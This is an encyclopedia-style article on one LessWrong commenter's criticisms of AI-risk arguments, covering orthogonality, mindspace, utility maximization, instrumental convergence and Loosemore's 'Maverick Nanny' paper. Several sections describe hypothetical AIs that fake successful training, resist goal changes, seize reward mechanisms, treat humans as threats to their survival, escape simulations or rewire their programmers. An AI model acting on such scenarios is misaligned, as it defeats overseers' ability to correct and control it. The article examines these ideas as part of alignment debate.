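# TheAncientGeek's criticisms of LessWrong arguments about AI risk

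## Who TheAncientGeek is and which arguments they were answering

TheAncientGeek is the pseudonym of a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. Many of the forum's members share his view that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably be a disaster unless its makers had first worked out how to give it the right goals. TheAncientGeek disputed the reasoning behind that view in many threads. They objected mainly to the inference that because an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, the machine people actually build will probably be dangerous.

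### The account and its record

The account's profile lists comments but no posts, which on LessWrong are essays with their own discussion threads, so TheAncientGeek left no essay that sets out the whole case. A reader has to assemble the views from replies to other people, many of them a sentence or two long and hard to follow without the line they answer. For example, TheAncientGeek replied "Individually, or collectively?" to someone who had proposed that a state of affairs is good if it engages our moral sensibilities.

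AI risk was one of TheAncientGeek's several interests. *All of TheAncientGeek's Comments + Replies*, the page that collects the comments, includes exchanges on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, whether the phrase "robot pain" means anything, and why philosophers rely on intuition. Two habits recur across these subjects and help in reading the comments on AI. One is separating claims that other people conflate. In a discussion of consciousness, for example, TheAncientGeek complained that many LessWrong writings confuse being understandable in terms of parts with merely being made of parts. The other is suspicion of ideal models. TheAncientGeek commented that because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, a mathematically ideal method of prediction, real reasoners are stuck with "a messy plurality of approximations".

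The profile shows no dates, so the period of activity is partly guesswork. In one thread where TheAncientGeek replied repeatedly, other commenters refer to Barack Obama as the sitting US president, so the thread dates from before late January 2017. Someone in the same thread uses the phrase "orthogonality thesis", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put into print in 2012. This is consistent with TheAncientGeek being active in the mid-2010s, but it doesn't establish when the account started or stopped posting. Other people made similar arguments in the same threads, and some archived copies are missing commenters' names, so not every remark that sounds like TheAncientGeek is theirs.

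### The argument in four steps

The argument that TheAncientGeek was answering appears in many versions. Its main steps are these:

1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently. (A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.)
2. Most possible final goals leave out human welfare.
3. A capable agent pursues its goal across everything it can affect.
4. An AI is therefore dangerous unless its makers specify good goals in advance.

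### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave step 1 its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom about which ends are worth having.

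The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions, which Bostrom regards as minor. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

He also framed the thesis so that it could hold even if there are objective moral facts. If anyone who fully grasps those facts feels moved to act on them, an agent might still be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This defense requires the moral faculty to be separable from general reasoning ability, and Bostrom claims only that it could be.

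The thesis is narrower than it can seem. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, says that the thesis is about the space of possible designs and leaves open what a human researcher would want to build. According to the article, the thesis requires only one possible agent for each goal, and it allows that some ways of building an AI may suit some goals badly.

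The Arbital article also defends a stronger form, in which a machine with a strange goal need not be twisted or defective. If aliens offered us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. A machine that wanted paperclips without any payment could reason the same way, at least as well. This argument is about how well such a machine could think and includes no estimate of how often engineers would end up with one.

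*General purpose intelligence*, a LessWrong paper written to defend the orthogonality thesis, shows why people there cared so much about it. The paper argues against people who assume that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". Its stated aim is to make them argue for their position instead of taking it as the default. The thesis serves that aim well, since a single possible counterexample refutes the claim that every intelligent machine must turn out good. But a forecast about a particular machine needs a probability, which the thesis doesn't provide. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the similar criticism that arguments like Bostrom's aim at the "very weak thesis" that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation.

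### Mindspace and Clippy

Step 2 moves from what is possible to what is typical. It relies on the idea of mindspace, the set of all possible minds, of which human minds are a very small part. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but their brains are nearly identical, and they are close together in mindspace. Even an alien that had evolved would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or make paperclips.

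The forum's stock example became Clippy, LessWrong's name for an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. People play no part in that goal, but Clippy is not hostile to them.

The Arbital article supports this picture with arithmetic. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. Any claim that some mind has a given property then has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, and any claim that no mind has it has as many chances to be false. But the same reasoning applies to every property, including benevolence. It gives as much reason to believe that kind superintelligences are possible as that paperclip maximizers are, and it doesn't show how common one is relative to the other.

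Even if the proportion were settled, there would still be a gap, because engineers do not pick minds from mindspace at random. Bostrom does make one remark about engineering, that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare or some other complex purpose. If he is right, that matters a good deal for step 2, but someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and reject this remark.

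### The expected-utility rule

Step 3 concerns what an agent does with its goal once it has one. The usual model on LessWrong is the utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. It has a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a number showing how much the agent prefers it. It also has a set of probabilities, where P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. The agent's rule is to choose the action a that maximizes

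Σₒ P(o|a) × U(o)

that is, the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility.

Suppose Clippy counts each paperclip as one unit of utility and can either repair an old machine, which will certainly make 100 paperclips, or build a new one, which has a 50% chance of making 300 and otherwise makes none. Repairing has an expected utility of 1 × 100 = 100 and building has 0.5 × 300 = 150, so Clippy builds. If Clippy first inspects the plans and learns that the new machine has only a 20% chance of working, the expected utility of building falls to 0.2 × 300 = 60, and Clippy repairs the old machine instead. Learning changed P and therefore the decision, but each paperclip is still worth one unit.

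Next, suppose Clippy is back at the original 50% and learns that the new machine would poison a town's water. The outcome "300 paperclips and a poisoned town" still scores 300, because U counts only paperclips. Clippy may know that people would call this wrong, but that knowledge can affect its choice only through P. For example, if the townspeople would shut the machine down early, building it is less likely to yield 300 paperclips. So on the standard model, learning more about ethics makes Clippy better at predicting people but no kinder to them.

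In the formula, U stays fixed because nothing in the rule revises it. That doesn't show that a real machine would keep its goals, but Bostrom gives a reason to think it often would. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a motive to protect them. The Arbital article gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and objects to them now. Clippy would likewise refuse a change of goals because it would lead to fewer paperclips.

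Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of trading partners, or because it has a final goal of becoming a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part would use more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. He notes that people often seem content to let their values drift.

### Why a harmless-sounding goal would cause harm

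The rule alone does not make an agent ambitious, so step 3 also draws on what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, better technology and more resources. Matter and energy are useful for nearly any purpose, so an agent seeking resources could use the matter in people's bodies. It could also see people as a threat to its survival, since they might try to switch it off.

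A modest goal may not keep an AI from gathering more and more resources. Bostrom considers an expected-utility maximizer that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could repeatedly check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, gathering resources to run the checks. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action scores higher, it never has a reason to stop. The example depends on the agent being a maximizer. One built to settle for 99.9% certainty would put the 32 paperclips in a box and stop.

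Bostrom's most dramatic version, in which self-copying probes colonize the universe, also assumes a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with technology that lets it expand using few resources. Agents that face competitors of similar power, or that lack the technology, may not find expansion worthwhile. Bostrom says strategic considerations complicate such cases in ways nobody yet fully understands.

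### Friendly AI

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's and MIRI's term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. According to step 4, its makers have to get those goals right at the start. A natural reply is that a superintelligence would be clever enough to work out what we had meant. The LessWrong essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* answers that reply. Programmers begin with a "seed", an early AI that goes on to improve itself. If the seed has no preference for acting as people would wish, the superintelligence it becomes will have none either, even though by then it will be able to achieve whatever goal it wants and could easily be Friendly.

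Correcting an AI's mistakes along the way may not work, because good behavior in the early stages would be poor evidence of good goals. A commenter under *The genie knows, but doesn't care* describes an AI whose makers press a reward button whenever it behaves well. This works while the AI is too weak to outwit them. Later the AI has a reason to pretend that the training succeeded, and it eventually turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry.

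"Friendly" also sets a far higher standard than the everyday word. Commenters in the same thread agreed that humans do not meet it, and one expected most people who use the term to call a human raised to superintelligence Unfriendly. Another would not reliably want to live under any such person, but granted that it might turn out all right, or at least better than the present. So a machine could fall short of Friendliness without being a catastrophe, and concluding that it is dangerous because it is not Friendly requires further argument.

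TheAncientGeek's main objections target steps 2, 3 and 4, and none of them requires step 1 to be false. Two of them target step 2 and the inference from it to step 4: that an AI could work out morality for itself, and that the number of possible minds is little evidence about which minds people will build. TheAncientGeek also doubts step 3, that a real AI would be a utility maximizer whose goals are unaffected by what it learns. These doubts belong to a wider dispute that includes a paper by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. The objections to Yudkowsky's metaethics, his account of what moral claims mean, target step 4, because that account supports the belief that a machine will not have good goals unless its makers put them there.

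## Does orthogonality make a dangerous AI likely?

TheAncientGeek argued about step 2 at length in November 2013, in a thread under a LessWrong post by another member, Chris Hallquist. The post was about whether any argument could persuade every possible mind. This question matters for AI because Yudkowsky had used it to dismiss the hope that a smart enough AI would work out morality for itself.

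### Arguments that would persuade any mind

A universally compelling argument is one that would persuade every possible mind or, in a weaker sense, every rational one. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) denied that there are any in the strong sense. He argued that there are so many possible minds that, for any argument, at least one will reject it. He also argued that whether an argument persuades a mind depends on how the mind is physically built. Suppose a machine accepts an argument, and at that moment one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor and a little grey man who climbs out at the same moment and sets the output to −3 volts. This machine would reject the argument, and nothing in the argument could prevent it.

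Yudkowsky thought people miss this because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reviews the program and overrules the bad parts. He replied that the program is all there is, so it is a serious mistake to expect every advanced AI to reach the right moral principle unaided. He was kinder to people, including himself in 1996, who hoped that an AI free of human demands would become virtuous on its own, but he thought they were wrong too.

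A commenter under his post suggested giving an AI a lot of knowledge about what people consider right and wrong, then letting it figure out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while the AI made that judgment, and where the code would come from. The commenter answered that if we knew what the code was, the AI wouldn't be smarter than us. This is partly right, since a theorem prover can find proofs that its programmers never thought of. But the programmers had to give it a standard for what counts as a proof, and people haven't agreed on an equivalent standard for morality.

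Hallquist (2013), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, pointed out to readers who had taken Yudkowsky's claim to be a special problem for ethics that it applies just as well to logic. Modus ponens is the rule that B follows from "if A then B" and A. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise imagines someone who accepts the premises of such an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise saying that if the others are true then so is the conclusion, but this gives the doubter another step to refuse, and so on forever.

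The same goes for learning from experience. Some possible minds believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. They can justify keeping a method that has always failed, because they take its past failures as a reason to expect success. Other minds never learn at all. Hallquist quotes Yudkowsky's example of an urn that a monkey has filled with ten balls, each with an independent 1/4 chance of being red. If the first three balls you draw are red, a mind that is certain about how the monkey chose will still give the next ball a 1/4 chance of being red, and no sequence of draws will change its estimate.

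Hallquist concluded that none of this makes truth a matter of opinion. The Earth is old even if no evidence could convince some possible mind of it. Likewise, the lack of universally compelling moral arguments neither refutes nor supports moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Hallquist also granted that such strange minds probably wouldn't evolve, or survive long if someone programmed one. TheAncientGeek wanted people to make the same concession when discussing paperclip maximizers.

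### Arguments that would persuade a sane mind

A commenter replying to Hallquist objected that people were using "universally compelling" in two senses. Nothing can persuade a rock, but the evidence for relativity might persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The commenter still saw a difference between physics and ethics, because a sane paperclip maximizer would accept relativity but no argument would make it value life or justice.

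Said Achmiz, another commenter, suspected that the weaker sense was circular. If "sane" just means having whatever traits would make our arguments convincing, we could equally declare that anything that dislikes ice cream isn't really a mind. Tyrrell_McAllister avoided the circularity by defining a sane mind as one that tends to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. TheAncientGeek added that we could inspect a mind's code instead of judging it only by whether it agrees with us. If it seemed to have everything it needed and still disagreed, "it may well be we who are wrong". These are good answers for questions of fact, but they carry over to ethics only if there are moral truths for a sane mind to find.

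One commenter suggested considering only minds that can function in a moderately complex world. This would exclude a mind that doesn't want to die but concludes that it should drink something it knows is poisonous, because it would soon die. The commenter thought this restriction might bring back universally compelling arguments in mathematics, but couldn't immediately see how to get anything interesting about morality from it.

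### TheAncientGeek's three premises

TheAncientGeek replied that these arguments matter because of a particular objection to the case for AI risk, that an AI could figure out morality for itself. They broke the objection into three premises:

1. A sizeable part of mindspace consists of rational agents that can be persuaded.
2. AI research is aiming for that part. (You could build an irrational AI, "but why would you want to?")
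3. Morality can be figured out, or expressed as a persuasive argument.

They found it odd that critics had focused on a version of premise 1, which they considered the most likely of the three. They wrote that the claim that morality can be figured out was the most contentious, but that hardly anyone had argued against it.

In another comment, which they defended as their own in later replies, TheAncientGeek accepted that Yudkowsky's point works against anyone who thinks a mind picked at random from mindspace would be open to moral persuasion. But the people TheAncientGeek had in mind, such as Loosemore and the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai, were instead assuming a reasonably successful project whose researchers meant no harm. TheAncientGeek thought a successful project would produce an intelligent AI, which would therefore be rational and so persuadable.

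The commenter nshepperd disputed the last step, arguing that a goal isn't a factual claim, so evidence can't show it to be false. An agent like Clippy, which simply picks whichever actions lead to its goal, would ignore a request to stop unless stopping helped it reach that goal.

TheAncientGeek appealed to the ordinary meaning of "rational", saying that we don't consider people very rational if they reject good arguments that don't suit them. TheAncientGeek granted that someone could perhaps build nshepperd's stubborn machine, but said that people can build all sorts of dangerous things and that what matters is what a well-meaning project would build. The reply was that "rational" could mean either "effective" or "like a human", but not both. TheAncientGeek said it could mean both, because there are effective humans. The answer was that this is like saying you can find the area of any quadrilateral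 by squaring one side, because some quadrilaterals are square.

The quadrilateral answer seems right. Researchers who want an AI that works have a strong reason to make it good at prediction and planning, but TheAncientGeek needed a further reason to expect that it would also revise its goals when it met a good argument. The three premises don't include one. An AI might figure out morality, or even be persuaded that killing is wrong, without changing what it does.

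### Would social life make an AI moral?

Desrtopa argued against the claim that morality can be figured out. They cited Yudkowsky's fable about creatures whose whole morality consists of sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct sizes, which turn out to be prime numbers. The pebble-sorters care about this as much as we care about justice, and we can understand their rule without feeling any urge to follow it. Desrtopa argued that minds probably don't tend toward what we call morality unless they developed in a similar way to ours.

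TheAncientGeek answered that morality "in a broad sense" will be necessary for any agents that live in a society, can cause each other pain or pleasure, and have to divide limited resources. This reasonably explains why very different human societies all have rules about violence and property, and it doesn't require an AI to share our tastes.

A commenter whose name no longer appears said the list was missing the condition that agents have about as little power as an average citizen. Modern liberal societies have rules that let people with different values live together when nobody is strong enough to impose their own values. An AI could become more powerful than an average citizen without a dramatic leap in intelligence. It could earn a lot of money, buy computing power and run many copies of itself, each earning more money and perhaps voting.

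TheAncientGeek accepted the addition but noted that four conditions are still much simpler than "everything humans value". They also thought the commenter was assuming that nobody really values morality and that people only go along with it because they have to. They suggested running virtual societies of AIs and taking AIs from those that hadn't descended into mass slaughter. Someone replied that this replaces the problem of making an AI that won't kill you with that of making a whole society of them. TheAncientGeek didn't mind, because they expected the AIs to work out their own rules, as in an evolutionary algorithm. When someone objected that a superintelligence would escape from the simulation, TheAncientGeek said they were assuming early "seed" AIs.

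Desrtopa granted that something like our morality would probably arise in minds shaped by a society like ours. But a mind shaped elsewhere and then placed in such a society needn't acquire it. A mind shaped where it was much stronger than everyone else might develop a "conqueror morality", and work out how hard it could drive its slaves without using them up.

TheAncientGeek's proposal therefore depends on an AI learning to cooperate while it is weak and still wanting to cooperate once it is strong. This isn't absurd, since people sometimes do it. But it requires the AI's values to be stable, and TheAncientGeek treated value stability as an unsolved problem elsewhere in the thread, when opponents relied on it to argue that Clippy would be dangerous.

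### From possible minds to probable ones

The discussion then turned to probability. TheAncientGeek wrote that real AI research "isn't a random dip into mindspace", since researchers will want to interact with what they make. TheAncientGeek's side of the replies that follow is identifiable because it continues the argument of that signed comment, but the archived copies don't name whoever was arguing the other side.

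TheAncientGeek called the orthogonality thesis trivially true on some interpretations and trivially false on others, and said that the true versions were useless as a step in MIRI's argument. They didn't list the interpretations. Presumably the trivially true one is that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and a trivially false one would be that every goal is equally likely in practice. The strong form in Arbital's article is neither, since it is a substantial claim about difficulty and doesn't include probabilities for different goals.

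TheAncientGeek wrote that perhaps 99% of the AIs in mindspace don't care about us, but that this doesn't mean there is a 99% chance of accidentally building a Clippy. To estimate that chance, they argued, we would have to weight the possible designs by the aims and limitations of real research.

The opponent agreed that aiming helps but doubted that it helps enough. The side of a barn a hundred paces away might make up only 1% of your possible targets, but you would still hit it easily if you aimed. You are also far more likely to hit a dime stuck to the barn by aiming than by firing at random, but you will probably miss.

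A calculation with invented numbers, which come from neither commenter, shows how much each side's assumption matters. Suppose 1 design in 100 is friendly, and builders' methods make them 50 times as likely to produce any particular friendly design as any particular unfriendly one. The friendly design then counts 50 times and the other 99 count once each, so the chance of a friendly AI is 50/(50 + 99), or about 34%. If only one design in a million is friendly, the same skill gives 50/(50 + 999,999), or about 0.005%. In general, if p is the share of designs that are friendly and k is the advantage that builders' methods give them, the chance is

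kp / (kp + 1 − p)

| Share of designs that are friendly | No advantage (k = 1) | k = 50 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 34% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 50% |

TheAncientGeek was right that p alone doesn't settle the question. Knowing that researchers are aiming at something doesn't settle it either, unless we also know how good their aim is compared with the size of the target. We also have no natural way to count designs. If we count a thousand trivial variants of one program as a thousand designs, p changes and k changes to compensate, but the real chance of getting a friendly AI stays the same. So we have to estimate k from evidence about how people build AIs and how their attempts turn out.

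TheAncientGeek argued that manufacturers already select devices for friendliness, because unfriendly gadgets don't sell, and that AI could develop from such devices step by step. An opponent objected that people cannot state their own desires precisely enough to make a very powerful AI safe, and that market feedback cannot correct a mistake that kills everyone. TheAncientGeek thought sudden catastrophe unlikely when progress is gradual. They also doubted that mathematical proofs of safety would be as reliable as their opponent hoped, because the systems would be so complex.

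Another commenter raised a problem with the training methods. Much of the best research of the time used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by receiving rewards. A dog trained this way may roll over for a treat until it discovers that it can jump on the counter and take all the treats. TheAncientGeek called such behavior a failure of intelligence as much as of friendliness. The commenter replied that, mathematically, it is a success, because the system has got as much reward as it can. If the commenter is right, researchers who want a cooperative AI could use a method that works as designed and still not get one.

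The table also counts all misses the same way, and TheAncientGeek didn't expect most of them to be dangerous. When Said Achmiz asked what would happen if researchers tried to build a rational AI and failed, TheAncientGeek asked in return what would happen if they tried to hardwire friendliness and failed. TheAncientGeek thought the second failure would be worse, and that a merely irrational AI would be about as dangerous as David Icke, the British conspiracy theorist. That comparison is reassuring if the failed AI is bad at thinking, but less so if it plans brilliantly and is irrational only in TheAncientGeek's special sense of ignoring good arguments about its goals.

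TheAncientGeek also told Said Achmiz that a possible but very unlikely danger is a "Pascal's Mugging", an argument for acting on a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous. They said MIRI needed a significant probability. Said Achmiz referred them to the "mounds of stuff" that Yudkowsky and others had written on the subject, and TheAncientGeek responded by pointing to "the many unanswered objections".

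### Rationality as a goal

TheAncientGeek agreed that friendliness would be a hard target to hit if it meant a "rag-bag" of human preferences that no one could deduce and someone had to wire in, but they were aiming for something else. They had in mind an AI with general-purpose rationality and a general-purpose morality that it could apply wherever it found itself. It would be friendly to whomever it lived among, whether humans or Tralfamadorians, the aliens in Kurt Vonnegut's novels, much as a person can be polite in a foreign country without having grown up there.

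To get such an AI, TheAncientGeek proposed giving it rationality as a goal. When LessWrong writers discuss AI, they usually use "rationality" to mean instrumental rationality, skill at getting whatever you want. TheAncientGeek meant the habits that the same writers recommend to people, such as being consistent, avoiding bias and basing beliefs on evidence, and wanted the AI to value these for their own sake. TheAncientGeek pointed out that the orthogonality thesis itself guarantees that such an AI is possible, and gave "Me. Most professional philosophers" as examples of minds that already have this goal.

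When asked how to program it, TheAncientGeek said that nobody had given a technical specification for Clippy either. The opponent thought Clippy would be relatively easy, because you could write down what counts as a paperclip, whereas nobody can write down human morality. TheAncientGeek replied that a stupid paperclip machine is easy to make but harmless, and that the frightening version also needs superintelligence and goals that stay fixed as it improves. That is a fair point about the total difficulty, but any superintelligence needs the intelligence, so the comparison between the two designs depends on how hard their goals are to specify and keep.

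The main objection to the proposal was that it hides the problem of Friendliness inside the word "rational". TheAncientGeek denied this, saying they weren't defining rationality to include morality, only suggesting that a sufficiently rational agent might be able to deduce morality. They added that rationality should be a simpler target than Yudkowsky's list of human values, because there are many ways to be biased and few ways to be unbiased.

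This doesn't explain why the agent would act on what it deduced. The commenter A1987dM had argued that you could convince a rational paperclip maximizer that killing people is evil, in our sense of the word, and it would go on killing them. TheAncientGeek objected that this assumed the agent was only instrumentally rational. The reply was that valuing rationality for its own sake makes no difference, because the pebble-sorters could convince such an agent that 15 is not a prime number without necessarily stopping it from making a heap of 15 pebbles. TheAncientGeek conceded that persuasion wouldn't *necessarily* work and said that it was a matter of probability.

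In the longer exchange, TheAncientGeek's opponent asked what an AI with *only* rationality as a goal would do. TheAncientGeek did not answer directly. They had already said that an AI that values rationality can value other things too, but this doesn't explain where those other values would come from. An AI that wanted only accurate, unbiased beliefs might have good reason to gather resources for more experiments, just as Clippy gathers them for paperclips.

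The opponent also asked for one scheme that would lead an AI to discover morality and care about it. TheAncientGeek said they didn't have to give one, since the default likelihood of objective morality "isn't zero". This is a weak reply from someone who had just complained about people treating possibilities as probabilities. They later put it better, saying they were arguing only that moral realism has some probability of being true, which reduces the probability that MIRI has correctly identified the problem and its solution. The size of the reduction depends on the chance that moral realism is true and the chance that, if it is, an AI would find the moral truths and act on them.

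People disagree widely about the first of these. The opponent in the thread called the chance of objective morality "infinitesimally low". In a later essay, *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a critic of the thesis puts moral realism at about 85%. The critic then offers a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by assuming it is true. Giving the wager a 50% chance of being sound, the critic raises the probability of realism to 92.5%. But the wager is at most a reason to act as if realism were true, and it can't make realism or a moral AI more likely.

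### Are AIs built or grown?

The argument about mindspace came up again on LessWrong in 2025. One person wrote that respect for the preferences of existing intelligent beings is a very narrow target in mindspace. Another answered that mindspace is only a set of possibilities, and that treating them all as equally probable is unrealistic when developers are trying to duplicate minds like ours.

The reply was that developers grow AIs rather than build them, through a process they don't fully understand, and steer their outward behavior in the hope that the right kind of mind lies behind it. The person who replied would have been much more optimistic if people were building AIs. The reply is a reason to think that k, in the earlier calculation, is smaller than the developers' good intentions suggest.

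The critic of the mindspace argument pointed out that nobody fully understands complex ordinary software either, and that we can learn about such systems by experimenting on them. In the critic's view, we would have to get alignment right the first time only if AIs improved themselves explosively or resisted correction. The other side replied that somebody understands each part of ordinary software, so those people together could eventually write a full explanation, whereas with AI we are not even 10% of the way there. They also said that a first attempt at aligning a superintelligence has to succeed, because a failure would kill you. The critic answered that nobody had demonstrated this.

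## Would a capable AI understand its makers' intentions and ignore them?

Builders would have a much easier task if a capable AI could work out what they intended. Many people expect that it could, reasoning that a machine clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would surely know that nobody wanted that. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, answered them in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. The essay quotes Richard Loosemore, whom TheAncientGeek had in mind in the mindspace thread as someone who assumes that the AI project is competent and well-meaning.

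### Why the genie doesn't care

Bensinger argues that a superintelligence could understand a wish without wanting to grant it. In the essay, someone asks a superintelligence to fulfill their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher thinks this is impossible, because an AI too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it would not be a superintelligence, and nobody built it to hate people. The wisher has overlooked the possibility that an AI, like Clippy, can know what people value without sharing those values.

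Bensinger argues that telling a seed AI to do what we mean may not work, because it may not be sophisticated enough to understand the instruction. Its programmers could tell it to drop its original values and become Friendly once it is smart enough to know what "Friendly" means. But they would still have to give it some way of recognizing Friendliness, and if their criteria were slightly off, it would adopt the wrong values. The superintelligence could have corrected the criteria, but the programmers need its help before it exists.

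Bensinger also doubts that understanding instructions is an easier problem than understanding values. "Meaning" might turn out to be thousands of separate problems, and an AI that understands an order could still carry it out in many different ways. He grants that code which made an AI care about its programmers' real intentions would work, but he thinks finding that code would be the same as solving the problem of Friendly AI.

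He expects intelligence to come first, because you can put a machine in a feedback loop with the world that rewards it for being smarter, but it is hard to build a loop that rewards better and better answers to ethical dilemmas. A commenter under the essay thought he was exaggerating the difficulty. The commenter wrote that people aren't born knowing what makes others happy and get by with general indicators like smiles and statements of approval. This is true, but people treat a smile as evidence of happiness and discount it if they think someone forced it. A machine would need to treat smiles the same way, instead of trying to produce as many as possible.

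### Loosemore's case that the nanny is incoherent

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argued that the standard AI disaster stories are self-contradictory. In its main example, people tell an AI to make humans happy, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore argued that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and he found it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it proposed the same thing.

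Loosemore argued, roughly, that any superintelligence will know its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have blurry edges, its probabilities contain errors, and when it runs out of time during a search, its conclusion can depend on where it stopped. For the story to work, the AI must go ahead with the drip plan even if the programmers tell it that the plan is the result of such an error. Loosemore called the assumption behind this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which the AI knows that it makes mistakes but treats its conclusions as beyond correction. He thought an AI with this contradiction in its design would probably notice it and redesign itself.

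The longer version that he posted on LessWrong adds that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence against the drip plan has probably ignored evidence on other occasions too. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore asked how a machine that had spent its "entire childhood" doing this could ever have become superintelligent. This is his best argument, because it makes a prediction about competence and doesn't depend on the AI sharing our values. But it works only if the drip plan comes from the same kind of failure as ordinary bad reasoning.

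Loosemore blamed the stories on one type of design, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores its goals and its knowledge of the world as explicit statements in the same format, and it maximizes expected utility. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single line of code contains the goal, so one badly written line can't ruin everything. He counted no logical AIs working at the human level, but counted people as about seven billion working swarm systems. If he is right about brains, the count supports his view that minds can work this way. It is weaker evidence that such systems are safe, since no human has had the power of the machines in these stories.

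Loosemore also took up an older dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal system learned to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling people. The AI then filled the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face. Loosemore suggested adding "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar, but worried that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI would do that without first asking the programmers whether it could.

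The two were describing different checks. Rewiring the programmers is an effective way to maximize their satisfaction, but an AI that needs permission before it acts would break that rule by rewiring them without it. Loosemore's permission check is better, although someone still has to define which actions need permission and stop the AI from asking in a way that manipulates the answer.

### What would the AI be mistaken about?

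The remarks below come from a long discussion of the LessWrong version. No signed comment confirms which of them are TheAncientGeek's, so they are best read as the thread's arguments, though several are close to positions TheAncientGeek took elsewhere.

An early critic asked Loosemore to imagine that programmers write down a definition of benevolence, B001, that differs from what people really mean by the word, B002. The critic asked why an AI that was maximizing B001 would switch to B002, even if it discovered the difference. Loosemore answered that this just repeated the story he had set out to refute. But he still needed to explain why the AI would switch, because the AI in this example has made no mistake about B001, B002 or what its programmers wanted.

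In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a branch of the same discussion, a commenter suggested that Loosemore was really criticizing "goal infallibility". An AI could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still have no way to conclude that its goal was wrong. If its goal is to make human brain chemistry match a recorded sample, arguments about true happiness are irrelevant to it. If its goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy, the programmers can convince it that it misheard them, but nobody can convince it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

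The objector asked "Which AI?" and complained that people kept treating a feature of one architecture as a universal truth. When the other commenter claimed only that programs execute their code, the objector pointed out that unstable programs do too. If a paperclip-making AI crashes because of a bug, we don't say that crashing was its goal all along. So the fact that an AI follows its code doesn't show that it will keep pursuing the same goal.

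This is why the objectors wanted a definition of "goal". Their opponent used the word for the system's most basic procedure, whatever that is, so if an AI can change what it values, the procedure for making those changes counts as its fixed goal. On that definition every AI has a fixed goal, but the goal might be something like "revise your aims when you learn more about what people want", which is very different from a paperclip maximizer's. Another objection in the thread was that the claim that any given AI will have non-trivial goals is an assumption that needs justification.

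Another objection was that the genie has to be compartmentalized, with its goals stored apart from its knowledge and not revised by it. It has to understand "happiness" well when it predicts people's behavior but use a cruder definition when it decides what to do. The objectors said somebody would have to design it that way. One LessWrong commenter compared this to building a car whose wheels fall off when you press a button on the dashboard, which is possible but takes extra effort for no benefit.

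That comparison is too strong. A chess program can learn a great deal about which positions lead to a win, but nothing it learns changes what counts as winning, and its programmers didn't have to take special steps to keep the goal separate. The objection is more convincing for an AI that takes its instructions in ordinary language, because it would presumably interpret "make people happy" with the same understanding of words that it uses for everything else.

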